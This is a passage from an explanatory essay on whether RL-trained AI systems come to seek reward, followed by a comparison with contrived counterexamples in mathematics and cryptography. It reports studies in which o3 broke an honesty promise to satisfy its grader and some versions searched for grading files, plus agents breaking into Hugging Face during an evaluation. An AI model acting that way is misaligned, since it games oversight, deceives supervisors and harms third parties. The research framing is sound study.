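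By the end, both accepted that ThermodynamicBot needs a utility function without exploitable flaws, but they still disagreed about whether capable AI systems would resemble it. ThermodynamicBot's defender had doubted that policy gradients alone could produce anything impressive, because they are a noisy and inefficient way to learn. That doubt now looks mistaken, since developers routinely use such methods to train language models to reason.

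### Choosing the best of 10,000 samples

An agent can also plan by generating a limited number of options and taking the one that scores best. The second commenter compared this to running an image generator 10,000 times and keeping the five images that a face-recognition program scores highest. Some meaningless patterns would score higher than any real face, but the generator rarely produces them, so the commenter was willing to bet that all five images would show faces.

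Choosing the best of $N$ samples can multiply the probability of a harmful plan by at most $N$. If the generator produces the plan with probability $q$ on each try, the chance that it appears among the $N$ samples is at most $Nq$, and it can't be chosen unless it appears. With $N = 10{,}000$, selection multiplies the probability by at most 10,000, or about $2^{13.3}$, which researchers express as 13.3 bits of selection.

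In the earlier example, with plans drawn at random from the million, $q$ is one in a million, so the best of 10,000 is harmful about 1% of the time.

| How the agent chooses among the million plans | Chance that it chooses the harmful one |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.0001% |
| Best of 10,000 random plans | 1% |
| ThermodynamicBot with $T = 1$ | 99.8% |

A better generator lowers the risk. If it produces the harmful plan once in $2^{30}$ tries (about a billion), the best of 10,000 plans is harmful at most once in about 107,000 decisions. But an agent that makes 100,000 independent decisions still has up to a 61% chance of choosing the harmful plan at least once.

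The protection also depends on keeping the generator unchanged. The other commenter expected that training it to favour high-utility outputs would eventually teach it to exploit flaws. If developers retrain the generator after each round to match the whole distribution of winning plans, the harmful plan's probability can grow by a factor of up to 10,000 per round. Starting from one in a billion, it could reach about 9% after two rounds and become almost certain after a third. With finite training data, though, the plan has to appear in a sample before training can make it more likely.

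Reinforcement learning on a language model does something similar, since it repeatedly samples answers and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An agent can therefore start like PolicyGradientBot and, after enough training, make some of the same choices as ThermodynamicBot. Turner's distinction between the two designs is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep behaving differently.

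### What repeated selection strengthens

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how this kind of selection changes any *trait* of a model's output. Let $s$ measure the trait in an output, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes that output's probability. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the output, its average level changes by

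$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is a case of the *Price equation*, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a task include reasoning about how the grader will score them, and a training step makes those attempts 1.5 times as likely. The average of $\omega s$ is 0.15, so the covariance is $0.15 - 0.10 = 0.05$ and the share rises to 15%. This can happen whenever attempts that contain such reasoning earn a higher reward on average, even if the reward doesn't target the reasoning.

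Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They gave some actions a trait that had no effect on the reward. Training strengthened the trait when better actions tended to have it and weakened it when worse ones did. If no action had the trait, training couldn't strengthen or weaken it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Except in a control without suggestions, each prompt also suggested an answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then measured how much a wrong suggestion changed the model's answers on 512 questions reserved for testing. The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

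These results support Turner's account of what reward does, since a trait can spread without the network pursuing reward. They also suggest that his reward button example should reassure us less. In the artificial policy, a trait that no action has stays at zero. But a language model gives some probability to almost every output, and an update that strengthens one action also strengthens similar ones. A robot that learned to press many useful buttons might therefore start pressing its reward button, even if it had never tried it before.

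Reasoning about the grader is especially likely to spread if it helps with many tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours this reasoning over behaviours that earn high rewards without it. In the model, sufficiently varied training can make the reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the training must be, and a plot of the variety needed against the initial frequency is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

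A simplified calculation shows how the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 training updates, each of which multiplies the weight of any strategy it strengthens by 1.01. With only one kind of task, a strategy specific to that task and a general strategy of working out what the grader wants can both benefit from every update, so neither gains on the other. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each specific strategy benefits from only 10 updates, which multiply its weight by about 1.1. The general strategy still benefits from all 1,000, which multiply its weight by about 21,000. It could start with 10,000 times less weight than a specific strategy and still end up with more.

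This calculation assumes that the general strategy transfers perfectly and gets as much practice as the specific ones, which is generous to a strategy that starts out rare. One reader of the post observed that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore favour general strategies of every kind, not only reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The prediction in *Physics of RL* that varied training favours reward-seeking is worth testing this way. If the prediction is correct, Turner's objection applies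 best to networks trained on a narrow range of tasks and becomes less reassuring as developers widen that range.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, directly tested whether models act on their beliefs about reward. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically, so they gave models false beliefs under which the two would behave differently.

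Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies follow the grader's preference, the model is seeking reward, at least on that task. The documents never described how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

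The two parties' preferences had to conflict because in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preferences, models applied them to others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European Union law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that OpenAI's leadership must favour it too. When the preferences conflict, this inference can't explain why a model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

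They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership opposite preferences about whether it should do so.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Broke its promise if the grader rewards honesty |
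|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A fixed habit of finishing tasks, or of keeping promises, would have produced the same behaviour in both copies. The late version did what it believed the grader rewarded, even though, according to the documents it was given, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. It often stated this choice in its written reasoning.

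The documents also drew attention to honesty, which probably made both copies more honest than they would otherwise have been. The late version already broke most of its promises before the training on documents, and it broke them about as often when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, so the documents didn't make an honest model lie. It largely stopped breaking them when it believed the grader valued honesty.

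Across 14 coding tests, o3's tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run, though the strength of the trend varied. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted this version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, while they shifted the ordinary version's by 33.

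These experiments support one step in the ideal agent's failure. AIXI changes its actions when its predictions about what will earn reward change, and late versions of o3 did the same in the situations tested. It is no longer safe to assume that a network trained by policy gradients acts only on tendencies unrelated to reward. Højmark and colleagues also report that when Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

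But they didn't find that o3 compares all available plans by expected reward, as AIXI does, and the promise test gave o3 no way to tamper with the signal. Pleasing a grader is also different from using a delusion box. The late version of o3 would have been honest if it believed the grader would reward honesty, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent would bypass the grader if it could.

Turner's central point also still holds. The early version of o3 received rewards in training but showed much less reward-seeking, so training with rewards doesn't by itself determine how strongly a network pursues them. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner when they note that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of it. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so the same model might reason about graders when it writes code but use simpler rules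 of thumb in conversation.

### How general is reward-seeking?

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a forum user who posts as vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That training used answers that a program can check, like much of the training behind current reasoning models. One negative result on another model doesn't contradict the findings about o3, but it counts against the claim that this kind of training always produces reward-seeking.

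Alexander Meinke, who worked on the o3 study, nevertheless thinks that models now become reward-seeking fairly consistently. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A model can do either without the other.

| | Earns reward as intended | Earns reward in an unintended way |
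|---|---|---|
| Reasons about what earns reward | Solves the problem properly because a grader would catch a fake solution | Fakes a solution because it expects a higher score |
| Doesn't reason about reward | Simply solves the problem | A game-playing boat spins around to collect points |

The boat has no concept of a grader, so its failure fits Turner's account, in which training strengthened a behaviour that happened to score well. The model that refrains from faking a solution causes no trouble under supervision, but it might behave differently if it expected no grader or one that was easy to fool. So watching for bad behaviour in training would reveal the boat's fault but miss the model's.

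Meinke cites a July 2026 incident as an example of how reward-seeking generalises. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation scored them. Meinke reasons that training can't have rewarded breaking into Hugging Face, so the agents must have worked out that step while pursuing a high score.

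That explanation is plausible, but a learned habit could have led to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that some versions of o3 often searched for the files that would grade them. If training had strengthened a habit of finding out how a test works, agents might have acted on it in places they had never been, without comparing plans by expected reward. The incident is evidence that interest in scoring can lead to serious harm, but it doesn't show whether that interest works like AIXI's objective or like Turner's trash-grabbing pattern.

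The distinction matters for preventing cheating. If a model has a habit of looking for grading files, developers might train the habit away. If it picks whatever it expects to earn the highest score, the same training may only teach it that graders penalise looking, and it could start again when it expects nobody to notice. In *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) raises a similar worry about *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable. They hope the model will then cheat because of the instruction rather than to earn reward, but the method might strengthen reward-seeking anyway.

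### An experiment that would separate the two accounts

Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by changing what models believe about a new way to earn reward. One copy of a model would read documents saying that a harmless-looking action, such as editing a certain log file, raises the model's recorded score, while another copy would read that the action has no effect on the score. Both would read that developers object to the action. The action must not resemble anything the model did in training, or an old habit could explain the result.

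| Test | If the model chooses by expected reward | If it has a learned habit of pleasing graders |
|---|---|---|
| Grader prefers a certain coding style | Adopts the style | Adopts the style |
| New action raises the score | Takes the action | Mostly ignores it |
| New action doesn't affect the score | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| New action raises the score by more | Takes it more often | Changes little |

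The existing experiments correspond to the first row, where both accounts predict the same behaviour. They predict different behaviour in the second and fourth rows. The fourth is useful because a model could generalise a habit of cheating to the new action, but it would then be unlikely to weigh the gain against the cost. Researchers could also raise that cost, for example by making the action use up time the model needs for its task.

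Another pair of documents could differ in whether they state that developers will use the score to train the model further. If developers won't, a model that values the score itself would still take the action, but one that wants a good score only to avoid being changed would have no reason to. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both motives, but only the first matches Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser.

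A negative result would mean little unless the models recalled the new fact while working. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to recall what they had learned from the documents, even when they could answer direct questions about it. Putting the fact in the prompt would cause a different problem, because models sometimes recognise such prompts as tests. In one case, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward this.

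Olmo would be a good model to start from because its developers have documented its training thoroughly, so researchers could check that the action is new to it. They could train several copies with equal compute, each on a more varied set of tasks than the last, which would also test the prediction about variety. If the copies trained on the most varied tasks took the new action, and took it more often for larger gains, Cohen and colleagues' assumption about motive would hold for those models and the ideal agent's failure would transfer to them. If those copies reliably recalled the new fact but ignored it, while still writing code in whatever style the grader preferred, Turner would be right about them even though they think about their graders.

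## How contrived counterexamples have fared in mathematics and computer science

Researchers can't run experiments on AI systems that don't exist yet, so some judge proposals for them by thought experiment. Some of these researchers point to mathematics and theoretical computer science, where people have long used invented problems. Christiano makes this comparison in *My research methodology* and says that people in those fields can surprisingly often either solve a problem or see clearly why they can't. But some well-known counterexamples in those fields made almost no difference in practice, while others looked harmless for decades before someone turned them into an attack.

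### Three ways to answer a counterexample

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos imagines a class arguing about Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If a polyhedron has $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces, the formula says that $V - E + F = 2$. For a cube, this is $8 - 12 + 6 = 2$.

The teacher presents a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. It starts by removing one face of the polyhedron and stretching the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. Since one face is gone, the total should now be 1. Drawing diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle doesn't change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Removing triangles from the outside, one at a time and in a suitable order, doesn't change it either. The last triangle has a total of $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$.

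The students respond with solids that break the formula.

| Solid | $V$ | $E$ | $F$ | $V-E+F$ | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | None |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | Flattening, because the inner surface is still closed |
| Square picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Flattening, because of the opening in the middle |
| Large cube with a small cube on top | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | Diagonals, because one line doesn't cut a ring-shaped face in two |

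One student insists that the hollow cube is a monster, not a real polyhedron, and rewrites the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this *monster-barring*. The tactic saves the formula, but the student needs a new definition each time someone finds another monster.

A more modest response is to narrow the claim to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. The narrower claim is true, but it excludes too many solids. An L-shaped block has a dent, yet it still satisfies the formula, since it has 12 vertices, 18 edges and 8 faces, and $12 - 18 + 8 = 2$.

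Lakatos prefers to find the step of the proof that fails and make its assumption a condition of the theorem. Euler's formula then holds for a polyhedron if it can be flattened after one face is removed and if every diagonal of a face divides that face in two. These conditions include the L-shaped block and exclude all three monsters. Carey's faulty robot similarly drew attention to an assumption of the off-switch theorem.

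Besides showing which solids to exclude, the counterexamples eventually led mathematicians to a formula that covers solids with tunnels. For a solid with $g$ tunnels whose surface is in one piece and has no ring-shaped faces, $V - E + F = 2 - 2g$. The picture frame has one tunnel, so its total is 0.

### A valid counterexample that users could ignore

A *linear program* is the problem of finding the best value of some quantity under a list of limits, such as the most profit a factory can make with the labour and materials it has. Every quantity involved is a sum of the variables, each multiplied by a fixed number. The permitted solutions form a polyhedron with one dimension per variable, and if there is a best solution, it can be found at a corner. The *simplex method*, in use since 1948, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the result. A *pivot rule* determines which edge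 to take when several would improve the result.

In practice the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty showed that it can grow exponentially. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, discuss a version of their example that is easy to follow. The goal is to make $x_d$ as large as possible, subject to

$$0 \le x_1 \le 1, \qquad \tfrac14 x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \tfrac14 x_{j-1} \quad \text{for } j = 2, \dots, d$$

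This is a slightly squashed cube with $2^d$ corners. If the method starts with every variable at zero and always changes the first variable on the list that helps, then with three variables it visits all eight corners, at heights 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1, even though the best corner is a single step from the start. With 50 variables, it takes about $10^{15}$ steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second.

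The example refutes the claim that this version of the simplex method is always fast. Researchers later found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule. But people kept using the method because the problems they had to solve didn't look like these examples.

In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation called *smoothed analysis*. An adversary picks the worst linear program they can, and then a small random number is added to every entry. Spielman and Teng proved that a certain simplex method is fast on average after this change, taking an expected number of steps that is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise. In the 50-variable example, the long path depends on tiny differences, such as the first step's increase of only about $3 \times 10^{-30}$ in $x_{50}$. Noise of a millionth in every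 entry would swamp them.

Their original bound was of the order of $\sigma^{-30} d^{55} n^{86}$ for $d$ variables, $n$ constraints and noise of size $\sigma$, according to *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025). Making the noise 100 times smaller therefore multiplied the bound by $10^{60}$. A 2023 result reduced that factor to 1,000. Bach and Huiberts reduced it to 10 and proved that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise.

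### Which small changes count

Bach and colleagues argue that smoothed analysis explains less about practice than it seems to. It appears to show that any small disturbance would remove the failure, but Spielman and Teng's noise replaces every zero in the linear program. In most real linear programs, more than 99.9% of the entries are zero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries, Klee and Minty's example survives, because its factors of 1/4 can vary independently between 0 and 1/2 without shortening the path.

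Independent random noise also describes real data poorly. In one standard test problem, independently changing each untidy-looking number in a constraint by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The numbers look random but probably depend on each other in ways that matter.

Bach and colleagues therefore read solvers' source code and manuals and talked to developers. They found that the major solvers add small random amounts to the problem's limits and accept answers that violate a limit slightly, typically by up to a millionth. Under assumptions based on these observations, they proved that a simplex method with such noise takes a polynomial number of steps on average. Their model still simplifies the software, since it uses exact arithmetic and one particular pivot rule.

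A tolerance alone can greatly reduce the number of steps in the 50-variable example. Suppose a solver ignores any variable that would improve the result at a rate below one millionth. The first 40 variables fall below that threshold, so the solver changes only the last ten and finishes in 1,023 steps. In the terms used for agent designs, the textbook method is a variant of the software, and the exponential running time is a property of the variant.

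A much stronger negative result arrived in November 2026. In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch had asked whether one can always get from any corner of a $d$-dimensional polyhedron with $n$ facets to any other in at most $n - d$ steps. In 2010 Francisco Santos found a polyhedron that needs about 5% more. Researchers turned to the weaker *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which says that some polynomial in $n$ and $d$ is always enough. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI has disproved that too.

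Klee and Minty's counterexample applied to one pivot rule, so a better rule might have avoided the problem. The new result applies to every pivot rule, because no rule can find a short route if even the shortest is too long. Yet Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, expects it to have little practical relevance. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions. More importantly, the result covers only methods that move between exact corners, which real solvers don't do. She concludes that the noise in the solvers provably speeds them up.

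An impossibility proof for every member of a class is as strong as a negative result can be, but it doesn't apply to designs outside the class. Nor is linear programming itself the difficulty, since other methods have long solved it in polynomial time. Kalai also reports that OpenAI found one whose number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on how many digits the input numbers have.

### Contrived failures that became an attack

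Cryptographers often rely on *hash functions*, which turn any data into a short string that looks random. To prove that a scheme is secure, they commonly pretend that the hash function is random, an assumption called the *random oracle model*. In 1998, Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi built schemes that are secure under this assumption but insecure with every actual hash function.

Their idea was roughly to add a trapdoor to an ordinary scheme, so that it reveals its secret key to anyone who submits a short program that correctly predicts the hash function's outputs. If those outputs were truly random, no short program could predict them, and the trapdoor would be harmless. But every real hash function is itself a short, public program, so an attacker can submit it and get the key.

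The example refutes the claim that every scheme secure in the random oracle model is secure in practice. It is easy to dismiss, though, because no sensible designer would add the trapdoor.

Something similar later happened with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a widely used way to prove that a computer did a calculation correctly. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a homework example. A student locks 100 answers in boxes, and a teacher opens ten at random. If 30 answers are wrong, the student has about a 2% chance of passing. To convince strangers who don't trust the teacher, the student can let a hash function choose the boxes, using the locked answers as its input, so that nobody has to be present to choose them.

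In 1996, David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that the Fiat-Shamir transformation is secure in the random oracle model. In the early 2000s, researchers constructed contrived protocols that become insecure after the transformation, whichever hash function they use. Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way", and many programmers assumed that real protocols were safe.

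Rothblum wasn't convinced. In 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, asked him to review the announcement of a prize for breaking Fiat–Shamir proofs that use a certain hash function. He thought the wording was too loose, given the contrived examples, and was surprised that the foundation's cryptographers hadn't heard of those examples. He began working with two of the cryptographers, Dmitry Khovratovich and Lev Soukhanov.

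"How to Prove False Statements: Practical Attacks on Fiat-Shamir" (2025) describes an attack on GKR, a protocol for certifying that a given program produces a given output. A version of GKR was already on the market. The protocol uses a hash to choose which steps of the calculation to inspect. The paper constructs a program that can compute in advance which steps will be inspected and make them look right, which lets someone prove a false output. This program can also be hidden inside another that does an ordinary job and gives the right results when run, and someone can still prove a false result for the combined program. The method works for any hash function.

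The 2025 counterexample is much more worrying than the 1998 one, in which the scheme itself was artificial. The 2025 protocol was natural and only the program was artificial, and an attacker may be able to supply that program.

Experts disagree about how much more worrying it is. Justin Thaler thought people were unlikely to choose such a program for a real application because others would be more efficient. In the short term, he worried more about ordinary bugs. Canetti pointed out that complex code is hard to check, so someone might slip the malicious part in unnoticed. Eylon Yogev believed thieves could use the attack to steal money. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, doubted it would lead to any practical attack and called the situations it covers "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)".

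The company that sold the system patched it quickly. The patch and a fix by Yogev and Gal Arnon both require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that it can't calculate the hash. Rothblum warned that blocking this attack doesn't rule out others.

In *How to prove more false statements*, Fenzi (2026) later extended the attack to systems that first run a program to generate the statement they will prove. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable when the generating process is expressive enough. Fenzi traced the problem to the hash that chooses the first check, which depended on the program. If the hash depends on the generated statement instead, the system is provably as secure as the same protocol without the generating step. Fenzi's fix is Lakatos's preferred response, except that it changes the design to meet the missing condition.

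*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) narrows the claim instead. It proves that a GKR protocol is sound when the checks are truly random, and explicitly makes no claim about the Fiat–Shamir version. But the running system uses Fiat–Shamir, so its users still need a separate argument that it is sound.

### Lynch on working in both directions

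The computer scientist Nancy Lynch has described how researchers decide whether a failure belongs to one design or to all of them. *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (Lynch, 1989) collects over 100 proofs that several computers or programs working together can't do some task, or can't do it efficiently. All of them rest on the single idea that a program must behave the same way whenever it receives the same information.

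In an early example, two programs share a resource that only one may use at a time, and each must eventually get a turn. They communicate through a single shared variable. The task is possible if the variable can take three values, but not if it can take only two. With two values, the first program can't always tell whether the second is using the resource or isn't interested in it. The first program must eventually go ahead when the second isn't interested, so it also goes ahead in an identical-looking situation where the second is using the resource, and the two collide.

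Lynch and her colleagues then studied $n$ programs. They had proved, under a technical assumption, that the variable needs at least $n/2$ values. They tried to raise this bound to $n$, because each program seemed to need its own value to record its presence, but every attempt failed. The reasons for the failures suggested what an algorithm would need to succeed, and they eventually found one that used only about $n/2$ values.

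Lynch uses the term *counterexample algorithm* for an algorithm that has no practical use but refutes a conjecture that no such algorithm exists. She recommends switching between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists whenever progress stalls. Her own guesses about which would succeed were wrong about half the time.

When an agent fails on a problem, a critic of its design can likewise try to prove that every agent of that kind fails, then use the places where the proof breaks down to look for one that succeeds. Diffractor's modified market was a counterexample algorithm of this kind for Troll Bridge.

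Lynch also shows how much can depend on an assumption that sounds like a technicality. She and two colleagues proved that no protocol can reliably deliver messages over an unreliable network if it labels its packets from a finite list. The proof assumed a limit on how many packets a message needs when everything goes well. Other researchers then found a protocol that delivers messages reliably without that limit, but it needs more and more packets for each message and so keeps getting slower.

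Engineers often keep trying after such a proof, and Lynch doesn't think this is necessarily stubborn. They may be able to accept a system that works with high probability. The proof is still useful if it leads them to state more precisely what their system does.

### Who chooses the problem?

Klee and Minty's example mattered little in practice because the people who write linear programs want quick answers and have no reason to submit a squashed cube with 50 dimensions. But if a company let strangers submit problems to a textbook version of the simplex method, the example would expose a security flaw, because a competitor could use such a cube to keep the company's computers busy for decades.

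Whether small changes remove a failure matters only when nobody is choosing the input. Changing a few random characters in Khovratovich and colleagues' program would probably spoil the attack, but an attacker has no reason to do that. The program also has to be tailored to the hash function. Tailoring might make a test unfair when someone designs a troll around one agent, but it is fair here because hash functions are public and attackers can tailor their programs to them.

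A flaw in an agent design that the agent would find by searching for high-scoring plans resembles the cryptographic case, even if nobody is trying to make the agent fail. A failure that requires an unusual world, such as one with a troll that can inspect the agent's reasoning, is closer to Klee and Minty's cube, unless somebody has a reason to build that world.

It is also harder to define a small change to an agent's situation than a small change to a linear program. A linear program's entries are numbers, yet researchers still disagree about which kind of noise is realistic. Demski's probabilistic agent refuses to cross the bridge however small the loss from an explosion, just as the cube keeps its long path when its factors of 1/4 are changed. But the agent would cross if the troll ignored the agent's reasons for crossing, and there is no scale for judging whether that change is small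 or large.

Engineers could also be relaxed about the simplex method because they had used it for 24 years before Klee and Minty's result, and a slow run is easy to notice and stop. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems much more capable than people, and a system that deceives its operators may fail without their noticing. The same odds of failure could therefore be acceptable for a solver but not for such a system.

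The results in this record also concerned precisely stated problems. Lynch writes that an impossibility proof "makes no sense at all without rigorous description", and that a result about a loosely worded problem can be true or false for trivial reasons. AIXI and the agents in Troll Bridge are precise enough for this kind of work. Many alignment proposals are not, and *My research methodology* concedes that the problem they address is "incredibly imprecise". A critic and a proposer who disagree about such a proposal may be unable to tell whether the critic has found a real counterexample or is just interpreting its terms differently.
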